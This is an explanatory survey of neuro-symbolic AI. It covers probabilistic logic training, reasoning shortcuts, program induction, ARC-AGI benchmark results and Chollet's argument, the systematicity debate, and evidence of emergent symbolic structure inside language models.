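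Scallop, a later system, can save time by keeping only the most probable derivations of an answer. If it kept just one in the digit example, it would use the pair 3 and 5 and estimate the probability of the sum as 0.30 instead of 0.37. Training would then ignore the other pairs, one of which might be right.

### How much data the rules save

In 2019, Jiayuan Mao and four colleagues published the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, an image question-answering system that cut the training data needed to a tenth. A parser turns each question into a short program. For "Is there a rubber object behind the green one?", the program finds green objects, then objects behind them, then the rubber ones among those. Each step passes on a probability for each object, so an error in the final answer can correct how the network recognizes "green" or "behind" without labels for either.

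This design saves data because every question about something green helps to train the same concept. A network that goes straight from image and question to answer also has to learn how the words combine. But Mao's comparison, reported in Scientific American, counts only examples of this one task. A model that has already learned about colours, materials and positions from other images and text might need far fewer examples, so the tenfold saving may not apply to the pretrained models now in use.

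Even when a rule clearly helps, the logic may account for only part of the gain. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, but a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logic in it, reached 96.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from pushing the network towards confident predictions on unlabelled images. With all the labels available, the rule made no real difference.

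### Right answers with wrong meanings

Suppose the training data consists of pairs of images, each image shows either a 0 or a 1, and each pair is labeled only with whether its two digits differ. A network that classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right.

| Images | Label | Swapped reading | Answer from the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Same | 1, 1 | Same |
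| 0, 1 | Different | 1, 0 | Different |
| 1, 0 | Different | 0, 1 | Different |
| 1, 1 | Same | 0, 0 | Same |

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. The network satisfies the rule and predicts every label correctly, but its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. More examples of the same kind cannot help, because the swapped reading also gives the correct label for all of them.

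Digit addition has no such problem if one classifier reads each image separately and the training data include every pair. Two images of the same digit d add up to 2d, so the classifier has to read each as d. With less varied data, shortcuts reappear. If the only training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

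A shortcut does no harm as long as the system is used only for the task it was trained on. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If it confuses the two, it still stops every time, although its explanation may cite a red light when it stopped for pedestrians. If the same network is used in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, it might drive on when there are pedestrians in front of it.

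Rules of the form "if P, then Q" allow an even simpler shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy such a rule by never predicting P. For example, it could satisfy the coffee rule by always predicting that nobody is happy.

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that checks whether a set of rules leaves only one possible reading of the inputs. In its first example, a network has to recognise the digits 0 to 3 using only the rules that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Eight ways of matching each image to a different digit satisfy these rules. Fixing which image is the 1 also fixes the 2, leaving only the order of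 0 and 3 open. But the check is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every set of rules.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. In the task with zeros and ones, a few labelled zeros would be enough to expose the swap. In harder tasks, such labels take a lot of work to produce, and a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations but misclassify symbols in the rest. Guaranteeing that it has learned the right symbols can therefore require labels for every combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes that need only a few labelled examples of each concept. The network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. This works if examples of a concept resemble one another in the network's internal representation, which is less likely for concepts that usually occur together.

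A second task can also help if it treats the confused symbols differently. Asking whether both digits are 1 would expose the swap, but asking whether they are equal would not. Another method, making the network redraw each image from its symbols, stops it from using one symbol for two different digits. It doesn't prevent a consistent swap, because the network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it is given the symbol "1". Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving data set BDD-OIA, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

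When the labels don't determine what the symbols mean, a network's probabilities should reflect that uncertainty. The usual assumption that the symbols are independent makes this difficult. Suppose a network is given images of a 0 and a 1, labelled only as different digits. If it assigns 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each for both images, independence implies that the digits differ with probability only 0.5, and training penalises this. The network can avoid the penalty by assigning either order a probability of 1, although the labels fit both orders equally well. Training several networks and comparing their readings can reveal such arbitrary choices.

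### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. His objection has a real technical basis. Gradient learning needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the error, but logic works with definite values. If the network in the first example had to output a single digit for each image, it would output 3 and 5. A slight change in its weights would leave both answers the same, so the gradient would be zero. Even if the answers were wrong, the gradient would still be zero and would give no indication of how to improve them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that putting an ordinary solver inside a network breaks the chain of gradients.

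One way to train a network through logical rules is to compute with probabilities. Each pair of digits either adds up to 8 or doesn't, but the probability of getting 8 is a smooth function of the network's outputs. This method preserves the exact meaning of the logic, but the counting it requires can take a lot of computation. Fuzzy logic avoids much of that computation but changes what the rules mean.

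Another approach leaves the solver unchanged and sends no gradient through it. In abductive learning, the solver looks for the smallest correction that would make the network's reading agree with the label. If the network reads two digits as 8 and 5 but the label gives their sum as 8, the solver can change the first digit to 3 or the second to 0. The network then trains on the corrected reading as if a person had labelled it. The logic doesn't have to be smooth, but the solver may choose the wrong correction. Reinforcement learning can also avoid the need for a gradient through the logic. AlphaProof, for example, learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, without a gradient through Lean.

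Networks in these systems do learn through discrete rules, so LeCun's word "incompatible" is too strong. He could still argue that the combination works poorly at scale, and results so far give this weaker claim some support.

### Why most of the tasks are small

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared three general-purpose systems on four small tasks. One task was digit addition. Another was answering the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about simple drawings, using 2,000 synthetic images. The table gives the training time per example in milliseconds.

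| System | Digit addition | Question about shapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 5.8 | 755 |
| Scallop | 6.5 | 13 |
| DomiKnowS | 37.7 | 81 |

DeepProbLog, which counts exactly, was the fastest of the three at adding two digits. On the question about shapes, its time rose about 130-fold, while Scallop's only doubled. On a toy task about people and places, DeepProbLog used 3.8 gigabytes of memory and Scallop used 0.3. Better algorithms can therefore save much of the time and memory, at least for problems of this size.

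The systems also take a lot of work to use. Sinha and colleagues had to write their own code to turn raw data into DeepProbLog queries, and DomiKnowS needed every possible query written out in advance. Someone has to choose the symbols and write the rules, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for open-ended subjects. Language models can now draft rules, though a wrong rule would train the network towards wrong answers.

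Exact counting is even harder to apply directly to language models. The probability that a model's text obeys a rule is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that obey it. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, and each token's probability depends on those before it, so shortcuts that rely on independence don't apply. Calling a solver as a tool avoids this calculation, because the model can use the solver without being trained through it.

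Researchers have used rule-based training in narrower fields. *sLTN* (2026) cites work that applies logic tensor networks to outlining structures in medical images, detecting manufacturing defects and checking offers in public procurement. In these fields, experts can often list the relevant concepts and rules in advance, and labelled examples may be expensive.

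## Learning programs from examples

DeepProbLog and semantic loss need a person to write the rules. In program induction, a computer searches for the rules itself. Given a few inputs with their outputs, it looks for a short program that turns each input into its output. A person can read the learned program and an interpreter can run it on new inputs, whereas a neural network stores what it learns as weights.

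Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, define the task as generating a program from an incomplete specification. A few examples leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified. Countless programs fit any three examples, including one that just stores the three answers, so the system needs a criterion for choosing among them.

### The shortest description

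One common criterion is description length. Given examples D, the system chooses the program P with the smallest value of

$$L(P) + L(D \mid P)$$

where L(P) is the number of bits needed to write the program, and L(D | P) the number needed to correct its errors on the examples. A program that stores every answer needs no corrections but is long. A very simple program is short but may need many corrections.

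In this small puzzle, the digits stand for colours:

```text
First pair            Second pair

0 0 3      3 0 0      4 0 0      0 0 4
0 3 3  →   3 3 0      4 4 0  →   0 4 4
2 0 0      0 0 1      0 0 2      1 0 0
```

Program A mirrors the grid from left to right. Program B also mirrors it, then changes colour 2 to colour 1. Suppose the language has 16 instructions and ten colours, so naming an instruction takes 4 bits and naming a colour takes about 3.3. Program A then takes 4 bits, and B takes 14.6 because it names two instructions and two colours. A correction to a cell must state which cell is wrong and which of the nine other colours belongs there. That takes 6.3 bits with one example pair and 7.3 with two, since there are more cells to choose from.

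| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair only | 4 + 6.3 = 10.3 bits | 14.6 bits |
| Both pairs | 4 + 2 × 7.3 = 18.7 bits | 14.6 bits |

Treating the changed colour as an exception is simpler when only the first pair is given, but with both pairs it is simpler to make it part of the rule. The two resulting programs give different answers on any new grid that contains a 2.

These lengths depend on the language. If it had no instruction for mirroring, both programs would be much longer, and some other program might be the shortest. The designers therefore decide which rules count as simple when they choose the instructions.

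### Narrowing the search

With 16 instructions to choose from, there are about 4.3 billion possible programs eight instructions long. A computer that tests a million programs a second can try them all in 72 minutes, but it would need nine years to try every program twelve instructions long.

A neural network can narrow the search by assigning a probability to each possible instruction based on the examples. If it gives the right instruction a probability of one half at every step, the system finds a given twelve-instruction program after an average of 4,096 random draws. That average still doubles with each further instruction. If the network gives just one of the twelve correct instructions a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead, the average rises to about two million.

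The other way to narrow the search is to make the programs shorter. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, did this by building a library of routines in three repeated stages. First, it used a neural network to guide the search for programs that solved a set of tasks. Then it looked for pieces that recurred in those programs and added a piece to the library as a new instruction if doing so reduced the combined length of the library and the programs. Finally, it generated random programs from the enlarged library, ran them, and trained the network to recover each program from its results.

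Suppose a twelve-instruction program consists of four routines of three instructions each. Adding all four routines to the library increases the number of instructions to choose from from 16 to 20, but shortens the program to four instructions. That leaves 160,000 sequences to try instead of 280 trillion.

Researchers now mostly use language models to write and revise candidate programs, in a loop like AlphaEvolve's that tests each program on the examples. Eric Pang's system also keeps a growing library, as DreamCoder does. In a similar system by Jeremy Berman, the programs are English instructions that a language model carries out, so a neural network acts as the interpreter.

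### Chollet's puzzles and his argument

Pang and Berman built their systems for ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The puzzles in the first two versions look like the one above, with grids of up to 30 × 30 cells and usually two to five examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. People find them fairly easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, was solved by at least two untrained people.

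Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem efficiently, because a system can acquire any particular skill through enough training. He argues that this ability needs program search joined to learned intuition. The argument has three premises:

1. A trained network fits a smooth curve to its training data, so it is unreliable on problems unlike those it has seen.
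2. To solve a new problem from a few examples, a system has to assemble a new program out of familiar parts, and this takes a search over discrete combinations.
3. The number of combinations is too large to search blindly, so the system needs a sense of which ones are promising, and networks are good at learning that.

Early results fitted the first premise. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the best systems of 2020 as mostly program searches in specially designed languages. Johan Wind's system, which won that year's contest, had no neural network. It later scored 39% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, although Wind had looked at those puzzles while designing it. In 2024, the language model Claude 3.5 scored only 21% on its own.

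Networks then improved through test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, used this method. According to NVIDIA, the company its developers work for, the team used large models beforehand to create practice puzzles, so the final networks only had to recognise and adapt patterns, not search for programs. Much smaller networks also did well. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million weights and improves its answer by repeatedly passing it through the same network. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half.

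The table compares these approaches. The scores for general language models come from Chollet and colleagues and from a list by the company IntuitionLabs. Pang's come from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| Approach | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
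|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search, no network | Wind (2020) | 39% | – | – |
| | AlexNot (2026) | – | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| Network outputs the answer | NVARC (2025) | – | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| | Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | about $0.002 (ARC-AGI-1) |
| Small recursive network | Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 45% | 8% | – |
| General language model | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| | Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026) | – | 84.6% | – |
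| Language model in a refinement loop | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness (2025) | – | 54% | $31 |
| Language model writes programs | Pang (2025) | 77.1% | 26.0% | $2.56 (ARC-AGI-1) |

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise holds for a network that has fixed weights and answers at once, but not for one that uses test-time training. Chollet and colleagues accept these results and fit them into the theory. They call test-time training a refinement of programs "in weight space", and say that a chain of thought can be interpreted as a program in natural language. In an earlier post, ARC Prize, which runs the contests, likewise said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 moved beyond pure deep learning through program search.

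If weights and chains of thought both count as programs, any system that adapts to a new puzzle confirms the second premise, however it works. The premise can be tested only if "program" means something discrete that the system finds by trying out combinations. In that sense, the premise is false for many ARC puzzles. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, starts from random weights on each puzzle, trains on no other data, and changes its weights only by gradient descent. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. Its training minimises description length, so a preference for short explanations does not require a symbolic program either.

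Attempts to follow Chollet's recipe literally did badly in 2025. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a program search that is guided by a network and keeps learning during the test. It beat search without learning for the same number of attempts, as the third premise predicts, but solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) reports a score of 1.67% after three months of work.

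A year later, a system that writes programs was near the top of the contest's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes how copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, write and test programs in separate workspaces before another agent revises their answers. The system scored 87.22%, running offline on four modest graphics processors. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The approach seems to have needed networks that were better at suggesting programs than those of 2025. But Gemini 3 Deep Think, a general reasoning model, had already reached 84.6%, so these results don't show that explicit program search is necessary.

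High scores have also become weaker evidence of fluid intelligence. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the right names for ARC's colours in its reasoning, although their prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles.

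### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a set of possible actions, and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

Writing programs helped a great deal at first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as an executable program, check it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way and 13.33% without it. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the harness replayed games that had gone badly and kept the better score. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model scored 85.1% with another code-writing harness, for less than $20 a game.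 Both harnesses also changed how the model tested its predictions and what it remembered, so the programs may not account for the whole gain.

By September a newer model could do most of this without such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on non-public games under two conditions. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Neither requires the model to write a program. The table also includes December's scores from Faisal. Costs are for the whole test.

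| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" for those who had long argued for symbolic models of the world, but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. The result supports the view that explicit rules are a good way to represent an unfamiliar game. But a network both wrote and followed the rules, which counts against the view that applying them requires a separate symbolic component.

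### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. Like AlphaEvolve, it uses evolutionary search, but hand-written pattern-matchers guide it. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set (16 of 120 puzzles), using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

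Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. That may be right, but the scores come from different test sets. The 13.33% is for public puzzles, while the leaderboard uses 120 that are not public. NVARC's 24.03% comes from a third, fully private set, so subtracting it from 31.53% doesn't give AlexNot's contribution. Developers can also adjust hand-written heuristics to public puzzles, even unintentionally.

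AlexNot shows that a system can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without a neural network, at less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. Chollet's third premise holds in a weaker form, since the search still needed guidance, but people wrote it, so no network had to learn it. It is unclear how far this approach can go. By December, according to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC combined.

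### Programs and direct answers

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained two versions of one language model, Llama3.1-8B, on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to output the answer grid directly. In their first experiments, most of the puzzles that one version solved were not solved by the other. Retraining with different random starting points gave much the same division, so it was not due to chance. The version that wrote programs did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while the version that answered directly did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

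The researchers then used more data and added test-time training to the direct version. They combined the two versions by running any program that reproduced all the examples and using the direct answer if none did.

| Method | Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Writing programs | 38% |
| Answering directly | 43% |
| Both | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

A model of this size and training therefore does better with both methods than with either alone. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that other teams found the same. Each method alone reached about 40%, and all the top entries that year combined the two.

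The experiment compares two uses of one kind of network, so it does not by itself show that intelligence needs two kinds of computation. The program-writing version also had an interpreter, which ran its programs exactly and let it test them. It could write up to 20,000 programs for a puzzle and discard those that failed on the examples, whereas the direct version had no such check on its answers. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the checking and the extra attempts rather than from how each version represented the rule. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

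Li and colleagues made the direct version's training puzzles by running Python programs, so it also depended partly on exact computation, although it needed no interpreter once trained.

The division may not last. Two methods that each solve 40% of the puzzles can solve entirely different ones, but two that each solve 90% must have at least 80% of all the puzzles in common. Li and colleagues say that, in theory, the two versions should converge with unlimited training data. But they thought that cleverer program search or more training data was unlikely to help, and called for new representations that are neither purely neural nor purely symbolic. Two years later, Frieder's agents used ordinary programs and a better language model to score 87.22% on a harder version of the test.

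## Symbolic structure inside trained networks

The programs that Frieder's agents wrote and the rules that GPT-6 Astra noted down while playing games are symbolic text that anyone can read. The networks that produced them work internally with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it is much harder to tell whether those vectors also have symbolic structure. If they do, a network alone could meet Newell and Simon's stricter definition of a symbol system, although nobody built symbols into it.

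### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known case that networks cannot replace symbols. They start from the claim that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that thought in general doesn't either.

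Some critics reply that people are less systematic than this. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. But someone who makes such mistakes can still rearrange a three-word sentence, so the mistakes show only that systematicity has limits.

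Fodor and Pylyshyn use symbols to explain systematicity. If a thought consists of a subject, a verb and an object, and "cats" and "dogs" can each fill either noun position, a mind that can think "cats chase dogs" can also think "dogs chase cats". But this explanation depends on the words being interchangeable. A programmer could write an entirely symbolic grammar that allows only "cats" as a subject and only "dogs" as an object. That program wouldn't be systematic, so symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity.

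Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network's states have no internal grammar and that training links them according to how often things occur together. On this view, a network could have a state for "cats chase dogs" but none for "dogs chase cats". Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

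Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that networks can at best describe how a brain implements symbols, much as a circuit diagram describes how a chip runs a program. McLaughlin (2009) puts this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. A network might escape this dilemma by turning the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive form, without first extracting the words as a classical program would.

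A second argument, from productivity, applies less well to today's networks. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this required a memory that can grow. Adding memory to a network of the 1980s meant adding units, which changed the network itself. A transformer can add to its memory by writing out its steps, up to the limit of its context window, without changing its weights.

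### Binding words to roles

The simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (4, 3) plus the vector for "chase", so the network gets no information about who is chasing whom.

In the late 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It gives each position in the sentence, called a role, a vector of its own. Each word, called a filler, is then bound to its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's:

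$$f\otimes r=\begin{pmatrix} f_1r_1 & f_1r_2\\ f_2r_1 & f_2r_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The representation of the sentence is the sum of these tables. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{dogs chase cats:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

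The results differ, and a simple calculation recovers the words. For the first sentence, multiplying each row by the subject role and halving the total gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is "cats". The object role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is "dogs". Each number in the table combines both words, so a person looking at them would probably not notice the structure. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

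A network could also distinguish the sentences by storing a separate vector for each word in each role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 10,000 words and ten roles, that would take 100,000 vectors, whereas binding needs only 10,010, one for each word and one for each role. Learning one of the combined vectors also would not give the network the others. With binding, a network that has vectors for "cats" and for the object role can represent cats as the object.

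### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky's proposal was originally a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations by themselves. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vector E with the equation

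$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum into a vector of the right size. The researchers decide which roles to look for, and training finds the values of the fillers, the roles, W and b that bring the result closest to the network's own vector. They then put the equation's vector in place of the original and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

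The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the equation preserved at least 97.3% of correct answers on average for every combination of task and architecture. It did badly when all the letters had the same role. But this version worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, because the original order no longer mattered. The method can therefore detect when a network does not represent order.

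McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each, they looked at the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, where a model can collect information about everything that came before. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. When they gave that network the equation's vector instead, it still reconstructed every sentence of the type "The spy helped the poet".

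With more varied sentences, the equation's vectors worked better than the originals, raising accuracy from 71% to 96% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the equation makes exact. But the equation also receives the words and their positions directly, so it can restore details that the model's vector has lost. The 96% therefore overstates how much of the sentence the model had kept. The test also could not show that the language models use the structure, because a different network read the vectors.

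A larger experiment on GPT-OSS addressed that issue. The researchers replaced the vectors for the whole input problem in every layer and let the model produce the answer itself.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's normal accuracy | Gap with the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% | 2.36 points |
| Logic | Choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% | Smaller |
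| Code | Predicting the result of a short Python function | Above 96% | Smaller |
| Language | Making sentences passive | 94% | Smaller |
| Language | Changing the tense, or forming a question | Above 96% | Smaller |

The best results came from roles designed for each task, such as "second letter in the list named x". Each token's vector had to encode both the token and the tokens before it.

The preserved answers show how GPT-OSS represents a problem but not how it solves it. The equation supplied the numbers in 7 + −6 × 3 and their positions, but the rest of the network still had to multiply and add. A computational paradigm includes operations as well as representations, and McCoy and colleagues leave the study of operations to future work.

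### Editing one part of a representation

If a sentence's vector is a sum of bound words, subtracting one word's term and adding another's should replace that word. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. For example, they gave the model −2 + 3 × −4 and changed the 3 to an 8 inside the network, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

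The researchers could also move a word without changing it. GPT-OSS had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and they edited its vectors to move "polite" from the object to the subject. In 98.0% of such cases, the model answered as if "polite" had described the economists. The researchers could usually change a word by editing only its own vectors, but changing its position usually required editing the vectors of other tokens too, so information about structure seems to be spread across the sentence.

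Such edits might still work if the network had learned "polite as part of the subject" as one indivisible unit. To test this, the researchers left certain combinations of word and role out of DISCOVER's training. If the network stored each combination separately, the equation could place the unfamiliar words only by chance, getting three of them right one time in six. With several unfamiliar combinations, the equation did much better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The evidence that the network reuses separate parts is therefore weaker for arithmetic, even though the edits worked.

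About one edit in ten failed, and McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbolic computation rather than implementing it exactly. The deviations might be noise, or they might help a network combine strict grammar with the looser statistical patterns of natural language.

Structured vectors also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues cite networks whose training data used the word "hedgehog" only as a subject, and which often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network might develop structured representations only for combinations in its training data. Then its vectors could look systematic while its abilities had the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

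### Training a network to be systematic

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni had already shown that training can close many of these gaps. They invented a language in which some words name colours and others are instructions for rearranging the colours.

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
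| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

In a made-up language, "wif" means green, "dax" means red and "lug" means blue. The word "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, and "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it. So "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, 25 people answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly.

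Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 tasks of this kind. Each task had its own randomly generated grammar, so the network could not memorise what a word meant and had to work it out from the examples. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn a new task. On the task given to people, the network's sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time. The most systematic version got everything right when it always chose its best answer. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training.

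The effect of meta-learning was clearest on SCAN, a test in which networks turn instructions into actions. In one part, a network is given a single example of "jump" and must then follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training had an error rate of 99.27%, compared with 0.22% for one trained with meta-learning. But the method failed every time on problems whose answers were longer than those in training, and on sentences in another test that had new and more complex structures.

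These results show that a network doesn't need built-in symbolic machinery to combine familiar words in new ways. They don't resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because Lake and Baroni tested the network's behaviour and did not examine whether it had learned to implement symbols. The ability also doesn't depend on their specialised training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found it in large language models trained on ordinary text, when they learned a task from examples in the prompt.

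### Attention heads that handle variables

Two years later, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identified part of a mechanism by studying how Llama3-70B completes patterns of arbitrary words. For instance, after "cup rain cup" and "door salt door", the correct completion of "leaf moon" is "leaf". The words are unrelated, so the model has to find the pattern A-B-A. It solved 95% of such puzzles.

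Yang and colleagues traced the work to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the earlier ones and record which position it matches, largely ignoring the word itself. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the examples to predict that the next item will be another A. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that A stands for in the current case, here "leaf", much as a program looks up the value of a variable.

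To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt to another. They paired an A-B-A prompt with an A-B-B prompt whose examples ended in the same words, so that only the rule could account for the effect. Copying the outputs of the first two groups pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Removing the most important heads from any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In a control experiment, they had to remove almost every head in the model to have the same effect. However, the supposed variables still carried some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues call the symbol processing approximate.

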